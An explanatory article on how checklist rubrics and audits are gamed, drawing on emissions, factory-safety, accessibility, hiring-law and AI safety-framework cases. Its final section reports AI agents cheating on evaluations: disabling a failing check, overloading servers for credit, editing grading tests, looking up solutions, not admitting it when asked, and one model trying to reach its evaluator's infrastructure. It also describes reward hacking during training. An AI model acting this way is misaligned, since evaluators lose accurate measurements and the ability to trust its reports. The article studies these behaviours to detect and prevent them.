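# How Checklist Audit Rubrics Get Gamed, and How Published Lists of Known Issues Help Close the Gaps

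## What a checklist rubric measures and what it means to game it

A checklist rubric is a written set of criteria with a rule for combining the results into a score or a pass. The form comes from education, but quality auditors use similar checklists in factories and offices, and security laboratories use them for IT products. In recent years, developers have also used rubrics to grade and train language models, the systems behind chatbots. Gaming occurs when a candidate is marked as meeting the criteria without having the quality they are meant to measure, whether or not anyone intends it.

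### The parts of a rubric

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, say that a rubric's criteria, or items, should be explicit, organised, separable into independent units, and checkable by different judges with the same result. The smallest form of criterion, which they call atomic, is a yes/no proposition. The instructions for writing medical rubrics in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) also require that each criterion measure exactly one thing, duplicate no other and fit the case at hand, and that the criteria together be exhaustive. Exhaustiveness is the hardest of these to check, because you can't tell what a rubric omits just by reading it.

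The candidate is the system, product or organisation under assessment. The judge (some papers say "verifier") is the person, program or language model that decides whether the candidate meets a criterion. The construct is the quality the rubric is meant to measure, such as safety or usefulness. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so a score is only evidence about it, and the strength of that evidence is the test's construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests) for language models. It found that 78.2% of the articles defined what they set out to measure and 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured it.

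### Why auditors choose checklists

The main attraction is that two auditors with the same list ask the same questions. Ward (2025), in *Strengths and weaknesses of the checklist approach to auditing*, points out that this allows comparison between repeat audits, and that a lead auditor can hand part of the list to a colleague without ambiguity. Checklists are also cheap: direct questions take less time to ask and the answers less time to record. AI developers have similar reasons for running benchmarks throughout development, according to Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*

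Written criteria may help most when the judge is a small model. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave language models of several sizes pairs of medical answers, one approved by practitioners and one the researchers had deliberately altered. Every model picked the approved answer more often with a rubric, and the smaller models improved most. The altered answers were not designed to exploit the rubric, so the result concerns ordinary mistakes.

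Checklist scores are also easier to challenge than an overall verdict of "poor", because a company that loses a point on a stated criterion can produce the missing document. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI companies out of 100 on their openness. Its team sent companies their scores, heard their responses and changed some scores before publication. The final average was 40.69, and IBM scored highest with 95.

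Ward acknowledges that yes/no questions can encourage a tick-box mentality, and that an auditor who follows the list is less likely to notice a risk that isn't on it.

### From ticks to a score

The usual score is the weighted sum of the criteria met, divided by the sum of the weights:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the candidate meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is that criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight puts long and short rubrics on the same scale. Gunjal and colleagues use this formula without the factor of 100. They set the weights by hand, from 1.0 for an "essential" criterion down to 0.3 for an "optional" one, and acknowledge that such weights are hard to tune. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) uses equal weights, so each of $n$ criteria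 is worth $100/n$ points.

Suppose a shop wants an automated support assistant and scores three candidates on ten yes/no criteria, worth 10 points each, with a pass mark of 80. Several criteria cover manners and form, such as whether the assistant greets the customer. One covers the privacy of other customers' data. None checks whether the assistant's statements about returns match the shop's written policy, which allows 30 days.

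| System | Criteria met | Score | How it behaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 100 | Invents a 60-day return window |
| B | 9 of 10 | 90 | Reveals another customer's data |
| C | 8 of 10 | 80 | States the policy correctly and protects data, with two minor lapses of form |

All three pass. C is the only one that a sensible shopkeeper would put in front of customers, and it comes last.

System A gets a perfect score because of a coverage gap, a way of failing the construct that no criterion mentions. The older term in testing theory is construct underrepresentation, which R Computing Lab's *Unified validity and threats* explains as a failure to include all aspects of the construct in the test. Neither heavier weights nor a more careful judge would have caught A, because no criterion scores the accuracy of the returns policy. Looking for such gaps means starting from the requirements.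 In *Rubricon* (2026), a language model labels each requirement of a task covered, partial or uncovered. The instructions allow "covered" only if the model cites a criterion that would penalise an answer for failing that particular requirement. A criterion such as "the response is well-organized" does not count. By that standard, the shop's returns policy is uncovered, however many criteria ask for clear and helpful replies.

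The rubric for System B contained the right criterion, and the judge correctly marked it as unmet, but the nine easier criteria that System B met outweighed this failure. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a medical benchmark with 30 equally weighted criteria per case, also acknowledges that equal weights do not capture how severe an error is and that its score cannot replace a full safety audit. A dangerous mistake on one of its criteria lowers the score for that case by about 3 points out of 100.

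Raising the weight of the privacy criterion can make B fail, but the weight needed grows with the number of criteria. If the other nine keep a weight of 1 and privacy gets $w$, B scores $9/(9+w)$, which falls below 80% once $w$ exceeds 2.25. At a weight of 3, B fails with 75%, while C rises to 83%. With nineteen other criteria, privacy would need a weight above 4.75, so an author who later adds harmless criteria can undo the protection without noticing.

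Penalties can also produce the wrong result. *CLR-voyance* (2026), a system for hospital decision support, assigns each criterion between −10 and +10 points, then calculates the score by dividing the points for the items present by the sum of the positive points. In that form, the shop's rubric would have nine criteria at +10 and a privacy breach at −10. B would get 80/90, or 89%, and still pass. C would no longer earn points for protecting data, so it would get 70/90, or 78%, and fail.

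*V-Rubrics* (2026), a training method for models that work with images, avoids this arithmetic with a veto, which cancels the credit earned elsewhere when a serious fault is confirmed. An audit can do the same with a required criterion, which a candidate must meet to pass, whatever its total. This would stop B but would not affect A.

### Who does the gaming

A coverage gap is a property of the rubric and can exist for years without causing harm. Gaming begins when an organisation, a training process or the system under test raises the score without improving the construct the rubric is meant to measure.

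An organisation preparing for an audit often knows what the auditor will ask. GlobalSpec's *ISO 9001:2000 Audit Procedures, Second Edition* lists, as one advantage of a checklist, that the auditor can provide it before the visit. Advance notice gives a firm time to fix real faults, but a less honest firm can use it to write the documents the criteria require without changing how it works. The people involved have motives, and an auditor can interview them and impose sanctions.

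A rubric can be gamed without anyone intending it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a judge scores them, and a program adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models this way on medical and science questions, with a separate rubric for each question. Even though a strong judge supplied the training scores, only evaluators who used the rubrics preferred the trained model; those who rated the answers without rubrics preferred the model as it was before training. The trained model did better on completeness and on criteria that check whether something is present, but worse on factual correctness, conciseness and relevance. Training produced long answers with more errors because the rubrics rewarded additions and left out important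 kinds of failure, much as the shop's rubric does with System A.

The system under test can also find its own shortcut during the test, a practice the US government has defined under the name "evaluation cheating." For example, the shop's test environment might hold a file of model replies, with no restriction on which files the assistant can open. The assistant could copy those replies and meet all ten criteria, and the shop would learn nothing from the score about how it behaves with real customers.

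Even a simple system can learn a shortcut. Eriksson and colleagues describe an X-ray classifier that appeared to detect collapsed lungs with high accuracy but had learned to recognise chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. Drains were visible in most of the positive training images, and when researchers removed the images with drains from the training data, performance fell by over 20%. The classifier learned the shortcut in training and then used it in the test, so the distinction between a gaming process and a gaming system is not sharp.

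### Honest error and false rejects

Many wrong scores involve no gaming. A judge makes a false accept when it gives a candidate credit for a criterion, or a pass, that the candidate does not deserve, and a false reject when it withholds one that the candidate does deserve. Mahmoud and colleagues measured both errors for several language-model judges, using answers from a model that had not yet trained against any of them. They compared each judge with the majority vote of three stronger models, which they treat as a better judge, not as the truth. On medical questions, 4.4% of GPT-5's decisions were false accepts and 3.0% were false rejects. For the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 10.3% and 6.8%. Qwen3-30B-A3B was much more lenient, with 37.1% false accepts and 1.0% false rejects.

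Before training, these false accepts are ordinary errors by the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and examined the medical criteria for which the model newly received credit at each checkpoint. The share of these that all three reference models rejected rose from 39% to 65% over the training run. The judge stayed the same throughout, so the rise came from the model's answers shifting towards ones the judge wrongly accepted. A growing concentration of false accepts under pressure to score well is therefore much stronger evidence of gaming than a single false accept.

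Candidates also make honest errors. System A may have picked up its 60-day window from another shop's website, without anyone tuning it to the rubric. Its pass is still a false accept, and the rubric still needs a new criterion, but it would be unfair to call this gaming.

False rejects come largely from criteria that require too much. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) gives examples such as criteria that require a particular tool or format when several would work, or that penalize an answer for a reasonable caveat. Tightening a rubric to prevent gaming risks adding such criteria. System C, the best of the three assistants, scores exactly the pass mark, and one false reject would lower its score to 70.

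### Goodhart's law

The general tendency behind gaming is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits it to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

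Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

- **Regressional:** selecting the highest scores also selects for the error in the scores.
- **Extremal:** at extreme scores, the relation between score and goal that held for ordinary cases may no longer hold.
- **Causal:** intervening on the score, or on something that feeds it, can break its link with the goal.
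- **Adversarial:** someone whose goals differ from the assessor's acts on the measure for their own ends.

A teacher who alters grades is an example of the causal variant, because the marks rise without students learning more. For the adversarial variant, Manheim and Garrabrant use the story, possibly a legend, of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. The variants often occur together.

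No rubric author can avoid the regressional variant. Write the score as $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the true goal and $\xi$ is error. A candidate with a very high $M$ probably has both a high $G$ and a lucky $\xi$, so its real quality tends to be lower than its score. How much this matters depends on how large the rare errors can be. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works through this model and finds only a very weak effect when the errors follow a normal distribution. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are more common than huge successes, $M$ and $G$ become negatively correlated among the top scores. Picking the top scorer is then worse than picking a candidate further down. A rubric that fails to check for some way of doing serious damage seems closer to this second case, although three assistants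 are too few to tell.

### The known-issues list

The shop will probably learn about the 60-day window from a customer, after publishing the rubric and the scores. It can then add the gap in its rubric to a known-issues list, which is a public, dated record of reported faults in a rubric or test, each with a status and a planned or finished fix. The shop's first entry might read: "No criterion compares stated return terms with the written policy. Open. New criterion planned for the next version."

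"Known-issues queue" is not an established term. The practice goes by several other names, including errata (corrections to a published text), interpretations (decisions on how to read it), technical decisions (rulings by the group that maintains it) and issue trackers (where reports arrive). Some of the clearest examples come from the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) is 263 pages long. Each entry has an identifier, a date, the passage concerned, a description of the problem, a resolution and a status of mandatory, recommended or open. Many entries are trivial, such as wrong cross-references, but others affect the requirements a product must meet. One rule listed two conditions without an "and" between them, so someone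 could argue that meeting either was enough. The board added the word and made the correction mandatory.

Groups that write requirements for particular kinds of product keep their own lists. Network Device iTC's *Network Device Technical Decisions* gives each ruling a number, a date, a status and the versions it affects. DSC iTC's *public review process* asks reviewers to file each public comment on a draft as a separate issue on GitHub, a site for shared software projects, and links proposed changes to that issue. Rulings also become part of the requirements. When NIAP (2019), the US body that oversees Common Criteria evaluations, issued version 1.3 of its requirements for application software, the change log recorded that the new text incorporated the available technical decisions.

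## Recognising gaming in audits of companies and products

An honest pass and a gamed one can produce the same scoresheet, so an auditor who suspects gaming has to look beyond the scoresheet. In the cases below, the useful evidence came from things the checklist did not examine, such as a car's exhaust on a public road or a factory's fire exit on an ordinary day.

### Behaving well only under test

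A manufacturer must certify that a car meets federal emission standards before selling it in the United States. The evidence comes from a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds while instruments analyse its exhaust. For the Volkswagen diesels in this case, the limit for nitrogen oxides (NOx), which can cause breathing problems, was 0.043 grams per kilometre. The laboratory test did not measure emissions during ordinary driving.

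Volkswagen installed software in its cars that detected emissions tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during testing, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the standard.

The discovery began when the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental organisation, hired West Virginia University to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on the road. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them on highways, city streets and a mountain road in California. Two of the cars also went through the standard test cycle in the state regulator's laboratory. The study identifies the cars only by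 letter, but Thiruvengadam (2019), a member of the team, later named the models.

| Car | NOx on the laboratory cycle (limit 0.043 g/km) | NOx on the road, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 |
| BMW X5 | No laboratory test | At or below 1 on most routes, about 10 on the mountain road |

The Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx on the road as it had in the laboratory. The team had checked several innocent explanations. A scan of the cars' computers found no fault codes. When the team ran its portable instrument beside the laboratory's equipment on the Passat, the portable one gave slightly lower NOx figures, so it was not reading too high. Cold engines emit more NOx, but the laboratory cycle included a cold start and the road runs began with a warm engine, which should have lowered the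 road figures.

The Passat also shows how a field test can miss the problem. It averaged six times the emissions limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, but stayed below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. A short check on a flat highway could have cleared it. The X5's result shows that one bad figure on a demanding route doesn't prove that a car is recognising the test. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars they had measured.

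The regulators found out why the numbers differed. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* says that the university's results led both agencies to investigate, and that Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015 after they demanded an explanation. The federal case eventually covered about 590,000 vehicles. The EPA also announced that it would screen for such software in future. The university's award for the project was about $69,000, by Thiruvengadam's account, while Volkswagen's criminal penalty alone was $2.8 billion.

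### Preparing for the inspector

SA8000 is a voluntary labour standard that covers health and safety, wages, working hours and child labour, among other things. Social Accountability International, a non-profit based in New York, created it in 1997 and leaves the inspections to other firms. In the summer of 2012 the Italian certifier RINA had a local company, RI&CA, inspect Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi. RINA certified the factory on 20 August. On 11 September a fire there killed more than 250 people.

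*Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, by the garment workers' campaign group Clean Clothes Campaign, summarises a federal report on the fire. The building had no fire alarms, and both exits on the second floor were permanently locked. An illegally built wooden mezzanine burned quickly and blocked the stairs.

The standard required a safe workplace, but the audit examined it only on days the managers knew about in advance. Social Accountability International's executive director said the managers had advance warning because this was a first audit for certification, according to Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster*. Some survivors said they had been coached to lie about their working conditions and threatened with dismissal if they didn't. A stitching supervisor told The New York Times, for *Certified Safe, a Factory in Karachi Still Quickly Burned* (2012),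 that managers put up first-aid boxes before inspections and put them away afterwards.

Another inspector, Abdulrauf Shaikh, had already seen some of this when he examined the factory in 2010, 2011 and July 2012 for a European clothing company that was considering placing orders there. He told The New York Times he found a locked fire exit each time. On the July visit, managers showed him forms, apparently signed by employees, confirming they had received safety and evacuation training. The employees told him they had never had the training or signed the forms. When he raised the problems with the owners, they replied that they had their SA8000 certification and didn't care whether he passed them.

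Six years after the fire, RINA (2018) defended the certificate, saying that the factory complied with the standard when it was audited and that conditions had changed by the time of the fire. Shaikh's account counts against this, because he found the locked exit in the same month that RI&CA finished its inspection. Both accounts could still be true if managers unlocked the door for one visitor and not for the other. RINA says it cannot release the audit report for legal reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether the auditors saw an open door or overlooked a locked one. An open door would suggest that the factory gamed the audit, while overlooking a locked one would be a false accept and the judge's fault.

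The auditor had reasons to be lenient. Pakistan's Commerce Ministry offered factories up to 400,000 rupees (about $4,100) towards an SA8000 inspection, but paid the full amount only if the factory was certified. The New York Times reported that RI&CA's inspections led to 118 certificates between 2007 and 2012, while Bureau Veritas, a larger firm, awarded 46 in Pakistan over a period twice as long. People who monitored the inspectors had told Social Accountability International that this looked suspicious. A high pass rate can have honest causes, but this one was visible years before the fire and could be checked without visiting a factory.

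Repeated audits had not helped either. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory fire in Karachi, Pakistan* includes a statement from a buyer that it had the factory audited four times, until no fire safety findings were left. The findings may have disappeared because the factory made real repairs, or because its managers learned over successive visits what the auditors looked for.

### Satisfying an automated checker

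Replacing the inspector with a program removes the coaching and the conflict of interest, but the program can only check for what it was programmed to detect. Lighthouse, a testing tool in Google's Chrome browser, scores a web page's accessibility from 0 to 100, meaning how well disabled people can use the page, for example by having software read it aloud. The tool checks the page's code for features such as a text description for each image, but it can't reliably judge whether the description fits the picture.

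In 2019 Manuel Matuzović, a web developer in Vienna, deliberately built a page that people could not use but that still scored 100 on Lighthouse, an automated accessibility test. The test did not require a person to read the page or complete a task on it. Matuzović published the trick himself, in *Building the most inaccessible site possible with a perfect Lighthouse score*, as a warning to other developers. He adds that other automated tools perform similarly and that he objects to developers relying on them without thinking.

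His page is an extreme case, and it doesn't show how often real sites with perfect scores are hard to use. But perfect scores were common in a public ranking of sites by Lighthouse accessibility score, kept by the project behind Eleventy, a tool for building websites. The May 2020 version listed 311 sites, and more than half of them, 161, scored 100 (Eleventy, 2020). The site owners had asked to be listed, so they probably cared about accessibility more than most. Because the score couldn't separate the 161 tied sites, the project ranked them with a fuller automated scan. It also warned that automated tools can detect only 20% to 50% of accessibility issues and that manual testing is always necessary.

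### Choosing to fall outside the scope

A company can also avoid a bad audit result by not having the audit done. New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law applies to employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. Within the year before a tool is used, an independent auditor must check it for bias by comparing how it treats people of different sexes and racial or ethnic groups. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

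The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and the city's rules define this narrowly. A tool that produces a score is covered if, for example, the employer gives that score more weight than any other criterion. An employer that treats the score as one consideration among several can conclude that the law doesn't apply. The employer makes that judgement itself and doesn't have to publish its reasons.

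In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to applicants. These numbers are very low, but they don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use an automated hiring tool, may use one the law doesn't cover, or may be ignoring its duties. The title refers to this uncertainty.

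The use of the tools themselves is therefore unmeasured, which also limits what anyone can learn from the published audits. An employer with an unflattering result has a reason to reconsider whether its tool is in scope, so the published results may be better than typical ones. Nobody has shown that employers did this on a large scale.

*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (New York State Comptroller, 2025) reviewed the city agency responsible for the law. The agency relied mainly on complaints but received only two about these tools between July 2023 and June 2025. Applicants who don't know a company uses such a tool are unlikely to complain about it. The agency also examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The auditors found more by reading the companies' websites more carefully, but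 confirming a violation would still require finding out which tools a company uses and how.

### Documents in place of practice

In Karachi, signed forms recorded training that workers said they had never received. A rubric that grades only documents can't detect this kind of difference between records and practice, even when the judges are careful and independent. Graders of AI companies' safety frameworks have described this limit in their own grading. A safety framework is a company's published policy for keeping the risks of its most advanced AI systems acceptable. It typically covers catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over a system.

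*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed one of the first rubrics for grading AI companies' safety frameworks. The rubric, developed at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), has seven criteria and 21 more specific indicators. Graders mark each criterion from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). Two criteria concern whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it. Three concern whether the company will follow it: how hard the commitments are to meet, how likely the company is to comply, and whether the people responsible have enough power. The remaining two cover transparency and outside scrutiny.

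Asking whether a company meets a criterion is easier than judging whether it does. Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively, that their list is probably incomplete, and that it weights all criteria equally. They suggest three ways to apply it: a survey of outside researchers, a survey combined with a workshop, and an audit. Only the auditor would have access to confidential information and key staff.

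*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI, 2025) takes a more detailed approach, scoring the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria are adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One, for example, requires the framework to state the maximum risk the company will accept in each area. A framework scores between 0% and 100% on each criterion, depending on how thoroughly it addresses it, and a vague phrase such as "may consider" earns less than a firm commitment.

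The overall scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion would reach 54%. Anthropic's score is for a version of its framework that it replaced in February 2026.

Stelling and colleagues say they take the frameworks at face value. They did not score companies' internal practices or other publications, such as research papers and model cards (documents that describe a model and its test results). Their method could therefore underrate a company that manages risk well but writes little about it, and overrate one that makes detailed promises and breaks them. It also can't measure the quality of a company's promises, so a company could earn credit for defining danger thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model before release.

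Their example of poor follow-through is xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework promised to share evaluation results. xAI's final framework also dropped specific capability thresholds that were in the draft, and Grok 4's cyber test results exceeded those thresholds. Although xAI scored only 16% overall, the case shows that a company can earn credit for a commitment and fail to keep it.

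The median score is 18%, so most companies don't seem to have written their frameworks to score well on this rubric. That could change if investors or regulators start to rely on the scores, because rewriting a policy takes far less work than changing how a company tests and releases its models. Stelling and colleagues recognise that public grading may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. California's SB-53 may discourage some of this, because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. But the fines also give companies a reason to promise less, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

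Comparing a company's scores on different rubrics can help to locate gaming. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers safety practices more broadly, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Both results could be right, because the two rubrics measure different things. But a company that scores much better on its documents than on its wider conduct is worth a closer look.

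### When a checklist improves outcomes

The best-known evidence that checklists can achieve more than paperwork comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist asks the team to pause before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. At each pause they confirm basic points aloud, such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Unlike with an audit rubric, the people who tick the checklist are also doing the work, and a tick is supposed to make them act.

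*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared patient outcomes at eight hospitals in eight countries before and after they introduced the checklist. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the inpatient complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no control group of hospitals, so other changes over the same period may explain part of the improvement.

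Ontario later introduced surgical checklists across the province and required hospitals to report publicly how often they used them. The hospitals reported very high compliance. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals for three months before and three months after adoption. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

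Several explanations could reconcile the two studies. Ontario's death rate was already lower at the start than the rate Haynes and colleagues recorded after their hospitals adopted the checklist, so it had less room to fall. Three months may also have been too short for teams to change their habits. In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that the most likely explanation was that teams had not really used the checklist. If he was right, a very large number of the hospitals' compliance reports were false accepts. Someone would have to watch the operations to find out which explanation is correct, because the death and complication rates can't settle it. The Ontario study does establish that a high rate of recorded compliance is poor evidence of a benefit to patients.

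### Matching the evidence to the route

Different kinds of gaming require different checks. An unannounced visit would have been a good way to find a locked exit in Karachi, but it would do nothing about an employer that has decided a law doesn't apply to it. Some of the better checks are also hard to arrange. German certifier TÜV NORD CERT's *SA 8000 Service Description* states that a company receives the audit plan at least two weeks before an announced audit. In a semi-announced audit, the plan arrives with the announcement. SAAS, which oversees SA8000 certifiers, sends its own assessors to watch them at work, and its *SA8000 Accreditation Issue Update Feb 2026* (2026) says these visits will remain semi-announced "where feasible".

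The warning signs in the table are reasons to collect the evidence beside them. All of them can have innocent causes.

| Route | Warning sign | Evidence that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaving well only under test | The candidate can tell when it is under test, or users report much worse results than the test does | Measurement in ordinary use, under varied conditions |
| Preparing for the inspector | Complete paperwork that staff don't recognise, or a certifier with an unusually high pass rate | Unannounced visits, private interviews with workers, and reports by other inspectors |
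| Satisfying an automated checker | Many candidates at the maximum score, or criteria that only detect whether a feature is present | People, including disabled users, trying to complete real tasks |
| Choosing to fall outside the scope | Far fewer results than the number of organisations the rule seems to cover | A count of all organisations that might be in scope, a written reason from each one that claims exemption, and inspection of how it uses the tool |
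| Documents in place of practice | Vague commitments, or revisions that weaken them without explanation | Records of past decisions, interviews with the staff responsible, and audits with confidential access |

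## Recognising gaming in tests of AI systems

Tests of AI agents, which are language models that can run commands and use other software, leave a much better record than the inspection of the Karachi factory, which nobody can replay. The test software usually logs every message and command, so an evaluator can check months later how a model got its score.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, did this with its own old logs. Hamin and Edelman published the results for CAISI in November 2025.

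### What counts as cheating

Hamin and Edelman define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what the evaluator wants a task to measure and how it works in practice, so that success is no longer a valid measurement. As with gaming in general, the model's motive doesn't matter. CAISI's *Background* adds that a model can cheat without breaking any written rule, because the evaluator's intent is what counts.

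CAISI divides cheating into two classes. In solution contamination, the model gets information that reveals the answer and that it wouldn't have in a realistic setting. Cybench, for example, consists of hacking puzzles from past competitions, in which the solver must find a secret string called a flag. Competitors often post walkthroughs online afterwards. CAISI's instructions did not forbid looking these up, and GPT-5 and o3 found some. Answers can also leak from the test itself. Agents found one Cybench solution in a configuration file, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, exposed later fixes through its tasks' version histories.

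In grader gaming, the model satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the task. The scorer for SWE-bench Verified runs tests on the repaired code. In one task, a bug caused a check inside the software to fail, and o4-mini passed by disabling the check instead of fixing the bug. In CVE-Bench, an agent must exploit a particular known vulnerability and produce a visible effect on a server, such as making it stop responding. The scorer checked only for the effect, so models that simply overloaded the server got full credit. The shop's rubric had the same kind of coverage gap when it gave System A a perfect score.

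Knowing which kind of gaming occurred helps an evaluator fix the test. An evaluator can address contamination by blocking a source of information, while grader gaming usually requires adding a check to the scorer.

### How often cheating succeeds

Hamin and Edelman report how many of all the logged runs ended in a success that the model owed to cheating:

| Benchmark | Class | Share of runs (lower bound) |
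|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| Cybench | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

People reviewed each of these cases, but CAISI acknowledges that its search may have missed others. The logs also came from tests run for other purposes, with different models and numbers of attempts, so the table can't rank the benchmarks precisely.

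A low average rate of gaming can hide a problem with one model. The SWE-bench Verified figures cover five models, each run once on 498 tasks. All five cases of grader gaming came from o4-mini, so its rate was 1% and the other four models had none. The percentages are also shares of all runs, including failed ones. If a model solved a fifth of the CVE-Bench tasks, a rate of 4.8% would mean that about a quarter of its successes were false accepts.

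CVE-Bench had only 15 tasks, and several models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4, found loopholes in some of them. When different models pass the same hard task in the same unusual way, the task is the first thing to inspect.

Failed attempts were much more common than successful ones. All 14 models that CAISI checked for flag guessing on Cybench guessed at least once, and none guessed correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, some models edited the tests that would grade them, but this had no effect because the benchmark restores those tests before scoring. Successful gaming was rare partly because some of the benchmarks' defences worked.

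The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. This rate is not directly comparable with CAISI's 0.3%, so the difference does not show a sharp rise in cheating. AISI tested newer models, included failed attempts, and counted only actions that were outside a task's scope or against its rules.

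The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more. AISI saw no clear trend and suspects that the details of training matter more than capability. CAISI cites work by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, who gave models deliberately impossible versions of common tests and found that more capable models generally cheated more. Impossible tasks leave no honest way to pass, which may explain some of the difference between the two findings. In AISI's most striking case, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. An evaluator who sees persistent cheating should check that the task has an honest solution.

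### Searching the logs

AISI found that asking models whether they had cheated, the simplest check, was unreliable. Models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The cheating often didn't appear in their written reasoning either. The actions in the log are better evidence, but there are too many for people to read them all.

CAISI therefore used language models as reviewers. According to CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, each reviewer received the full log of a run, the score, information about the intended solution, and a rubric written for that benchmark. The rubric listed the known ways to cheat, with examples of what to flag and what to leave alone, and included an "other" category for anything not on the list. The reviewer gave each finding a confidence score from 1 to 10, a reason, and the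 numbers of the relevant messages, so that a person could go straight to them. CAISI averaged the confidence scores from three reviewer models and reported findings with an average of 5 or more.

The early reviewers were deliberately too strict. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* gives the example of telling them to flag any internet search, or any success that differed from the intended solution. People then read the flagged runs and refined the rubric. Starting strict makes sense because a person can dismiss a false alarm but will never see a run that no reviewer flagged. Disagreements between reviewers also helped, since they often pointed to an unclear rule.

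Reviewers raised some false alarms because they lacked context. Competition puzzles hide flags in strange places, so an honest solution can look like a trick, and the reviewers improved considerably once they had the intended solution. They also needed examples of innocent behaviour, because many agents went online to install software or read documentation, as a human programmer would.

AISI ran its automated monitor on cheating that people had already identified, to estimate how much the monitor missed. This check is useful, but it can only cover kinds of cheating that someone has already recognised. AISI also has people review the logs behind the capability results it publishes.

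### Rewriting an ambiguous rule

CAISI found from the logs that some of its own instructions were at fault. On CVE-Bench, it had told models to use only the information, files and machines provided, and warned that looking up "additional vulnerability details" would mean failure. Yet CAISI considered it reasonable to download the target's source code, because human security researchers often do. A cautious model might have avoided this legitimate method and scored lower than a less cautious one that used it. The instructions also didn't say that models had to use the specified vulnerability, which was the point of the task.

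The new rules allow a model to download and inspect the source code but forbid it to look up analyses of the vulnerability or code that exploits it. Causing the required effect in any other way, such as by overloading the server, counts as a failure under the rules. The clearer wording also reduced false alarms from the reviewers.

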